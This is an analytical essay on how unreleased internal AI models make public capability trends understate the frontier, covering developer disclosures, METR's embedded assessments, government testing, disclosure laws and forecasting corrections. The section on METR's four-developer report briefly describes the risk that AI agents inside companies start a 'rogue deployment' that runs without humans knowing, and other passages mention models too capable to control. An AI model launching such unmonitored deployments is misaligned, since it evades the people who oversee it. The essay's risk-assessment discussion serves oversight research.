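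The July 2025 olympiad result also included the total number of problems, with five of six solved, but The Decoder noted criticism that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the model's design, training data and costs. The published success rates fell from 83% in that result to 50% and then 9%, even as the models got better, because the problems changed from competition questions with known answers to questions that no one had answered. Success rates are useful for measuring progress only if the models have tried the same problems.

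Reported costs can partly substitute for a count of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra. The tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's public model Sol. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is the total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog note with the same title, read it as up to $2,000 for each. The figure covers only the solved problems, and Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent a similar sum on without finding a solution.

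### True statements that mislead

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes its models as of 15 July, shows how a statement can mislead readers even when its numbers are correct. The company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR's reviewers also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

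The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader with only the public sentence could easily have imagined 1.3. Anthropic did give one hint by writing that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. In its review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

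That threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July 2026 requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic lists the updated threshold among the changes since its previous risk report, so the "not met" findings in February and August refer to different wordings of the threshold.

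Anthropic later described its speed-up in other ways. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. In early November, it told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. "Not yet 2", "at least 1.5" and "may imminently meet" could all describe a factor of 1.9. Someone collecting data should record them as an upper limit, a lower limit and a warning that the upper limit is close. The upper limit is not firm either, because Anthropic was giving its best guess and did not rule out a higher value.

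A developer's choice of measure can have the same effect as its choice of words. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Its lead was larger on CoBench, an internal test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers once solved. Zvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on this test and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff, so Model 2 covered more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5's score to that level. To its credit, Anthropic published both results, but readers of a summary that quoted just one would get a very different idea of the model depending on which it was. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, which is true on both measures but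 doesn't indicate the size of the improvement.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence than either test. In February 2026, Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and asked for a larger survey with finer answer options.

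In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra uses a simple model to explain why this implies a much smaller speedup in the progress of Anthropic's models. It assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so software progress speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour, or about 3.5 times. Growth in training compute, the other source of progress, does not speed up, which lowers the overall factor to between 2.2 and 2.6. The factor drops further because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that doubling overall progress now takes about a tenfold gain in labour. The polls are therefore roughly consistent with METR's estimate of a doubling, although METR treated them as very loose evidence.

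### Which way a developer is likely to lean

Developers want investors, customers and recruits to think that their models are ahead, and a score like 25% is effective publicity when nobody else has reached 2%. But developers also have reasons to look less advanced than they are, because strong results may prompt regulators to step in or show rivals that a method works. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

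A company's own safety rules can also give it a reason not to report that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic planned to have four safeguards in place by the time its models reached the research threshold, including unusually ambitious security projects and complete logs of its AI development. Zvi judged that the company was not close to finishing them all. If Anthropic had announced in August that it had crossed the threshold, it would have been admitting that it was behind on its plan. Zvi also expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

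None of this shows that Anthropic hid its progress. It disclosed Model 2 voluntarily, gave METR the private version, and let METR publish the view that the company may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had a reason to stress acceleration, because its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down on the grounds that AI was increasingly building its own successors. An investor filing also creates mixed incentives, since the sentence that warns of a risk also advertises a strong model.

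It helps to consider the audience for a developer's claim. OpenAI gave its high figure for o3 at a product announcement, and Anthropic used its cautious wording in a document about risk. Each leaned the way one would expect for its audience. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but it is reasonable to give more weight to statements that go against the developer's interest, such as a low score at a launch or an admission in a safety report that a threshold is near.

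### What a usable report contains

Before evaluating GPT-5 in 2025, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A reader of an ordinary announcement can look for six things.

| Item | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | which checkpoint it tested, and whether customers can use it | the o3 that OpenAI sold differed from the o3 that it demonstrated |
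| Date | when it ran the test, and when staff first used the model | Anthropic's August report described the models of 15 July |
| Computing power | tokens, time or cost per problem, with failures included | a cost of $2,000 for ten solutions leaves out the problems that the model failed |
| Scaffold | the tools the model had, and any human help | o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's set-up and 11% in Epoch's |
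| Attempts | how many problems and tries there were, and how it picked the answer | 372 results mean little without the 4,000 problems |
| Test exposure | who had the questions and solutions, and whether it trained on them | OpenAI owns most of the original FrontierMath problems |

Stating these things would help rivals little, since hardly any of them reveal how the developer trained the model. Publishing logs would be even better. Epoch publishes logs of its FrontierMath runs on the public problems and recommends them as the best way to understand its settings.

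If the number of attempts or the computing power is missing, it is safest to read the score as an upper limit on what the model does in one ordinary attempt. If the model version is missing, the score should not go into a data set as the released product's.

### Placing the result on a public scale

A score on one benchmark becomes much more useful if the developer ran the same test on released models that already have an ECI score. The curve behind the ECI gives a way to convert it. For a score s, written as a fraction, define

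y = ln(s / (1 − s))

On the ECI's curve, y rises in a straight line with capability. Take two released models, A and B, with ECI scores C_A and C_B, and an unreleased model X that the developer tested in the same way. Then

C_X = C_B + (C_B − C_A) × (y_X − y_B) / (y_B − y_A)

Suppose A has an ECI score of 150 and solves 40% of the benchmark, B has a score of 160 and solves 70%, and X solves 80%. The formula gives X a score of 164.3.

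The set-up must be the same for all three models. If X scored 80% only because the developer gave it more computing power than A and B, and would otherwise have scored 75%, its correct place is 162.0. The extra computing power would have added 2.3 points, or two months of progress at the current rate. On a similar benchmark, the difference between o3's scores of 10% and 25% would be worth almost nine points.

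Chance matters even more. With 200 questions and independent errors, the 95% range for X is about 4.5 points either way, nearly as large as the gap a four-month delay would produce. Four such benchmarks would halve the range, which is a good reason to follow Epoch's rule of excluding models with fewer than four results.

The benchmark should also rank the released models in the right order, and CoBench doesn't. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, but outside estimates put Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161, below the 162.5 of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. With these two as A and B, the formula would place Model 2 at about 158, below both models it beat. CoBench therefore can't be used to place a model on the ECI, though it may still measure some part of research skill.

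The AECI is a better link because it combines many tests. Adding Model 2's lead of 1.5 points to Fable 5's score gives about 164, or slightly less if Anthropic's scale is stretched. That is 1.5 points above the best public model on 15 July, compared with the 4.7 points expected from a four-month delay. The gap is smaller partly because Anthropic had released Fable 5 just five weeks earlier, and the gap tends to be smallest soon after a release.

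## Using government tests and embedded evaluators

METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on scores for unreleased models, but Kinniment and colleagues based the regular capability update fifteen days later on public models only. METR's staff therefore know more about the true frontier than METR's chart shows. Some government testers are probably in the same position.

Anyone with this kind of access could tell forecasters how a developer's best internal model scores on a tracker's own tests and when staff began using it. They could do the same for models that are never released. The dates may be more useful than the scores, because uncertainty about the delay widens the estimated gap more than uncertainty about the doubling time does. Publishing a date a few months late would also reveal very little to rivals about how the developer built the model.

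### Britain's trend report

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from more than 30 systems. The report covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, autonomy (such as simplified AI research tasks), loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society.

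Some of the institute's results resemble METR's. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models can do half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. The institute used METR's method for the cybersecurity measurement but relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take. With an eight-month doubling time, a four-month delay would hide a 1.4-fold increase in task length.

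Each line on the charts shows the highest score that any model had reached by a given date. The report does not compare named models or developers, and it covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. A flat stretch therefore means only that no released model set a new record, as on METR's and Epoch AI's charts. The newest models had been out for about two months when the report appeared, and by December 2026 they were more than a year old.

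Government testers sometimes see things that customers cannot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers (programs that catch dangerous requests). If the institute also tested unreleased models, its charts would need little change to include them, since they already show the best result so far without naming whose model achieved it. But a rise on a day when no company released anything would reveal that an unreleased model existed, so the institute would have to plot results by quarter.

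Access to an unreleased model might not be enough to measure the frontier. The institute says it may generally underestimate the ceiling of capabilities. It found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. On that benchmark, a new model in a basic scaffold has typically failed to beat the previous generation in a good one. A tester who receives the model without the developer's tools could therefore miss more than a generation of progress.

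### Early access in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that events in the following weeks made it a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

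The withdrawn models were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. If so, the public lost its best model for 19 days, while Epoch's data still listed it under its release date of 9 June. The public waited 105 days for an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview if the wait ended at that first release, or 127 days if it ended when the model returned. Either date is defensible, but a data set should use the same rule for every model. GPT-5.6 raises the same problem because it began with a limited release, which does not end the release lag.

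The framework has added nothing to public trends so far. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has tested, how long each test took, or how the models scored.

### How much a pre-release test can recover

Even a fully open version of the framework would do little to shorten a long delay. Suppose a developer's staff start using a model on 1 January, the government gets it on 1 June, and the public gets it on 1 July. From January to May, government testers know no more about the model than the public does. If they published a score on the day they received it, the public would learn of the capability five months late instead of six. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the public figure would be too low by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.2.

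Testing and writing up the results take time as well. If the government gets a model a months before release and publishes its score p months after getting it, then

months recovered = a − p, or zero if p is larger than a

If evaluators get access 30 days before release and need three weeks for their work, the public sees the results about nine days before release. A report published two months after release, as the British one was for its newest models, gives no head start, because anyone tracking the trend can already test the model by then. A constant head start also doesn't change the slope of the trend.

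The test can even widen the gap by delaying release. If a developer would otherwise have released a model after four months but waits an extra month for the government, the factor rises from 2.2 to 2.6. The test adds no delay if the government runs it while the developer is preparing the launch anyway.

A model that its developer never puts forward for release is a bigger problem, because a test tied to release never happens. Anthropic said it had no current plan to release Model 2, so under such a rule the government could have waited indefinitely to test it. Withheld models are also unrepresentative. If companies increasingly hold back models because they are too capable to control, as some of their staff reportedly want, pre-release tests will miss the models that matter most for measuring the true frontier.

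### What disclosure laws require

Some laws apply to internal use as well as release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reviews rules from California, New York and the European Union.

| Rule | What it requires for internally used models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use | the public |
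| California's SB 53 | quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of that risk | the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | a safety framework that covers internal use, and quarterly risk summaries | the summaries are confidential |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | reports on how a model has been used, including in developing other models | the EU's AI Office |

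The public mostly gets descriptions of procedures. Neither the California law nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose or publish. A regulator might therefore learn that a company has assessed the risks of a powerful new model without receiving a score or a date of first use to plot.

California's law requires a developer's published framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". The release lag begins roughly when extensive internal use does, so a state office could learn about a model months before a federal tester who waits for a planned release. To provide trend data, the quarterly summary would also need to include a score and a date.

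*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. One of its four priorities is a broad account of how internal models' capabilities differ from public models'. It also suggests reporting scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to internally used models. It gives lower priority to how long each model has been in use and the time horizons of its tasks. Those two facts would help most with correcting a capability trend, though the paper's ranking makes sense for judging safety.

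A written report is also hard to check. The same paper concedes that a developer could understate its internal models' capabilities if no outsider can examine them. It argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because a published record can embarrass a company later. That argument is weaker for confidential summaries, which only a regulator can compare with later events.

### METR's report on four developers

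Evaluators who work with a company's internal systems don't need to wait for a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one argument for the approach, because models meant only for internal use can escape tests that a planned launch would trigger. In late 2025, METR was planning to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

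The first result was METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing, and found it plausible that they could start a minimal one. METR studied capabilities as part of this risk assessment and did not set out to extend its chart.

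*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR collected the information. METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question needed an obvious link to the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes, which ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group within METR could see and discuss all of it. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the companies could not approve or block the report itself.

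This procedure suits a specific question about safety better than a survey of progress. A request for the date when staff first used each model would have needed its own risk justification. The procedure is also slow. The report came out about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, long enough for the frontier horizon to grow by a factor of 1.5 at the current doubling time. METR's finding that no internal model was significantly ahead of the best documented public ones did not cover models the companies finished during those nine weeks.

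### The terms at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or nearly 28 person-weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's first embedded assessment, a test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March, took one person three weeks. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

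In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the arrangement as "employee-like access" and said that METR would publish its results. According to a passage of METR's report quoted by Mowshowitz, the material included benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, and forecasts of a future model's results. These data would be very useful to a forecaster outside the company.

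Little of it became public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's approach to risk assessments, which it had published in October 2026, allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. The public also learned about the faster growth on Anthropic's index, but learned less about most of the reasons for it.

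Two earlier reviews show that the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much remains hidden. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, was written under weaker terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only the internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February risk report, which contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But that report only summarised the internal tests and staff survey it relied on heavily, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

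Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that there was some disagreement among METR's staff about what the data meant. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have helped narrow these down, but they have not seen the evidence.

The assessment also covers only one company, which invited METR in. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well. A trend built from such reviews would have a bias that is hard to correct. An on-site investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research in July and August doesn't solve this problem, because it dealt with a security incident, lasted only six days, and did not let the evaluators query the model involved.

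Evaluators may get more regular access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has promised ongoing access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR published its Anthropic assessment a week after the work ended. If quarterly reports came out that quickly, the published information would be between one week and a little over three months old, compared with roughly three to six months now. The improvement would depend on the reports including capability scores.

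### Publishing a score without giving away a secret

Developers could let evaluators publish a capability figure in several protected forms. To compare them, suppose the best public model has an ECI score of 174, the best internal model has 179, and the frontier is rising steadily by 14 points a year. The internal model then leads by 5 points, or a little over four months of progress.

| Form | What the evaluator publishes today | What it implies about the lead | What a rival learns |
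|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed score | 175.5, as of three months ago | about 5 points, if progress was steady | the developer's exact position three months ago |
| Score band | between 175 and 180 | 1 to 6 points | the developer's rough position now |
| Anonymous industry maximum | 179, no developer named | 5 points | that somebody has reached 179 |
| Yes or no | no, not more than 7 points ahead | less than 7 points, or six months | very little |

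When progress is smooth, forecasters can correct a delayed score by adding three months of growth. This fails if the company has just made a jump. A delayed score also improves an estimate of the current gap only if it is published before the public gets an equally good model. But even scores published a year late would correct the historical record. Combined with the dates of first use, they would show how long models typically stay internal and which were never released, and they would let researchers properly test whether including unreleased models makes the trend steeper.

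A band is only useful at the right width. A five-point band covers more than four months of progress, about as much as the gap it is meant to measure. But a much narrower band would protect little, because ECI scores for leading models are uncertain by about three points either way. Bands also leak information when a developer crosses a boundary. If the published band moves from 175–180 to 180–185 between two quarters, rivals know the company passed 180 in that time.

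The anonymous maximum comes closest to the definition of the true frontier. It needs an evaluator that has access to every leading developer and gives them all the same tests. METR had access to four companies in the spring, so this is feasible. If one strong developer stays out, the maximum becomes a lower bound. Picking the highest of several uncertain scores also biases the result upwards, as it does on the ECI. Anonymity is also limited in such a small industry, because the leader will recognise its own score and the others will learn how far behind they are.

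A yes-or-no answer discloses the least and can still be informative if the threshold is well chosen. At the current rate, a "no" at a threshold of seven points would mean the delay is under six months and the public time horizon is too low by a factor of at most 3.2. That would rule out the high case described earlier, which has an eight-month delay. A "yes" would give only a minimum for the delay and the factor.

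METR's finding about the four companies was already an answer of this kind, but "significantly more capable" gives forecasters no threshold to use. Anthropic did name a threshold when it said its speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, but its central estimate was so close to two that the answer was misleading. An evaluator could avoid both problems by fixing the threshold in advance and answering "too close to call" whenever the threshold lies within the estimate's error range.

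The most useful arrangement would probably be a yes-or-no answer each quarter, followed a year later by exact scores and dates of first use. The quarterly answer would warn of a widening gap, and the later data would show whether the answers had been right. A regulator could instead publish the highest score without naming its source, if the confidential summaries it receives included scores on common tests.

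### Objections from companies and on grounds of national security

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A score on a general index reveals far less than information about computing power or training would. Anthropic has published such figures before, including Model 2's lead on the company's own index and detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. This suggests that it can tolerate publishing a score, at least when it chooses the timing.

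The proposed redaction rules may still let a developer withhold a capability score. Charnock and colleagues describe limits suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. A company preparing a launch could plausibly call its best internal score commercially sensitive. To prevent this, an agreement would have to state that the evaluator may always publish the capability score.

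A harder objection is that disclosing a large internal lead could push rival developers to move faster. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises this worry about companies shifting computing power towards internal research. It suggests giving sensitive details only to regulators, releasing some facts after a short delay, and replacing exact figures with normalised summaries. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because every other company could still learn from an anonymous maximum that a higher level is possible. However, rivals already hear about internal models through gossip and press reports, which may exaggerate a lead as easily as understate it.

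Embedded evaluation also creates burdens and risks for the company, regardless of what gets published. Staff have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. Documents that the company shares may become easier for a court to demand. Evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their task. To address these problems, Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed laptops, limits on what evaluators can take off site, and waiting periods before they can join a competitor. Banking supervision and nuclear power have long used resident inspectors, so the practical problems are at least familiar.

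The national security argument against openness is that it helps foreign governments. Cotra agrees that letting everyone see all AI research would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. That argument concerns code, model designs and experiments, and it applies less to a single general score. A high score could still help a foreign intelligence service identify which company's model is most worth stealing. Publishing the score without naming the company would reduce that risk, as would keeping separate scores for cybersecurity and biology within government. The British institute already publishes trend lines for both fields while withholding the details of its high-risk tasks, but it does so for released models.

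The forms of disclosure that best protect a developer are also the hardest to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so readers can form their own views. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company. If an evaluator gives only a bare "no", readers must trust it in the way Cotra wants to make unnecessary. An evaluator could meet part of this demand by publishing the list of tests, the number of runs, the scaffold and the rule for choosing the best model, while withholding only the score. Cotra acknowledges that even METR cannot be fully open, as it did not share the prompts or code behind its investigation at OpenAI.

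Lawmakers could also see the evidence privately. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Congress could then judge whether the gap is larger than the redacted version suggests, but forecasters would still have to work from the public chart.

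## Adjusting forecasts for models that outsiders cannot see

A forecaster who works from a public chart needs to correct it only if an unreleased model could settle the question being forecast.

### Which models can settle the question

Many forecasting questions resolve on public systems, such as whether METR's chart will show an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026. A hidden model cannot make the answer yes. If the public always gets a capability four months after the developer, the public trend line already includes that delay, and extending the line gives the right date. Subtracting four months from that date would make the forecast worse.

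A forecast's inputs can still be out of date. A company's internal models preview what it will sell over the next few months, so their scores nearly settle a question that closes within that time. For a question that closes in two years, the scores help mainly by showing sooner whether the pace has changed. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated from public models that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months. Its central forecast was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. Someone who had seen the companies' internal scores in the spring would have known a few months earlier that no slowdown had begun.

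Other forecasting questions cover any model that exists, released or not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could have such an AI months before releasing it. Such a question needs a correction for that delay and a rule for determining the answer.

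That rule is hard to write. Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether AI was at least doubling Anthropic's pace of progress on 15 July 2026. In August the company's public answer was "not yet", but in November METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's threshold. The question would have resolved to no if it closed in September, but would probably still be in dispute if it closed in December.

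Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be proved true or false, and describes what progress before 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to come true. Outsiders can check some of that progress even if they never see the final model. A good forecasting question about hidden models should also name the evidence that counts (a system card or an evaluator's statement, for example), allow a year or so for it to appear, and specify how the question resolves if none does.

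### Moving a date

Suppose the best public model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026 and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The public frontier then reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in late June 2027. If the delay is a steady four months, an internal model reaches 160 hours in late February 2027.

Now suppose internal progress stays the same but companies hold back each new level for longer. The delay is four months for the 40-hour level, six for the 80-hour level and eight for the 160-hour level.

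| Time horizon | An internal model reaches it | Public date, steady delay | Public date, growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | July 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| 80 hours | November 2026 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 160 hours | February 2027 | June 2027 | October 2027 |

The public date for 160 hours slips by four months, and the public doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to 5.6, although internal progress has not slowed. A forecaster who trusts the slower public trend will also misdate internal progress. In October 2027, that trend puts the next doubling, to 320 hours, in April 2028. Subtracting the old four-month delay gives an internal date of December 2027, but an internal model reached 320 hours in June 2027. The estimate is six months late because the delay for that level has grown to ten months.

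The wording of a question can change its probability a great deal. In the steady case, suppose the forecaster's error in the public date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. The chance that a public model reaches 160 hours by the end of March 2027 is then about 16%, and the chance that any model, public or hidden, has done so is about 63%. But a question about any model can resolve to yes only if outsiders learn of the result. If a model that is still hidden at the end of March has a 40% chance of being revealed before the question closes, the probability of a yes is about 35%.

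A correction of a few months can also be small compared with other disagreements. The original forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. At the current pace, raising the requirement from one month of work to one year delays the forecast by about 13 months, about three times the four-month correction.

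The choice of tasks matters just as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Redwood had expected a ratio of about four. A 20-fold difference corresponds to more than 15 months of progress, so a question about "month-long tasks" means little without a specified test.

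### What forecasters expected before November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual look at nonpublic evidence, so the size of their revisions roughly measures how much they had been missing.

In the spring, most outside estimates of AI's effect on research were low. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true figure was closer to 1.6, according to Todd. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 as a whole.

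Forecast dates for research automation had been moving earlier, but slowly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly. Lifland and colleagues translate METR's later assessment into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

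Hidden model scores explain only part of the surprise. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated change in Anthropic's trend only from about 1.7 to 1.9. In late September, the company had also said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by at least 1.5 times. The evidence outsiders lacked was mostly about causes, and they still lack it because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

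Forecasters had also misjudged how capable a model must be before it speeds up research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would double the pace of their research once models reached time horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 if the trend continued. METR found that Anthropic's research pace had doubled when the best public model had a time horizon of about a week. Six months is about 26 weeks, so the two horizons are nearly five doublings apart, and a four-month release delay would account for only about one of those doublings.

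### Cotra's argument

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra argued that a doubling of overall progress means AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration.
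2. They must therefore grow more than twice as fast as they used to. If better methods supplied a share s of earlier progress and overall progress is now a times as fast, the multipliers must grow 1 + (a − 1)/s times as fast. With a = 2, that is 3 times if methods supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
3. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour alone has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
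4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That is why Cotra puts the gain needed today at about 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.
5. Better models will speed up researchers further, and those researchers will build better models sooner. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

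The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. If better methods supplied half of earlier progress, an acceleration of 1.3 requires 2.6 times the labour and an acceleration of 3 requires 25 times, even before allowing for step 4. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is also weaker support than it looks, since Todd notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

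Step 5 is the most contested. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. A doubling of progress is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still matter later. Some of the recent speed-up may also have come from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which would have happened without AI's help.

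### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, focusing on when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group expects it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

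They got there by several routes.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste (skill at choosing what to work on) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
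| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data about a single company. The last method gives later dates if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

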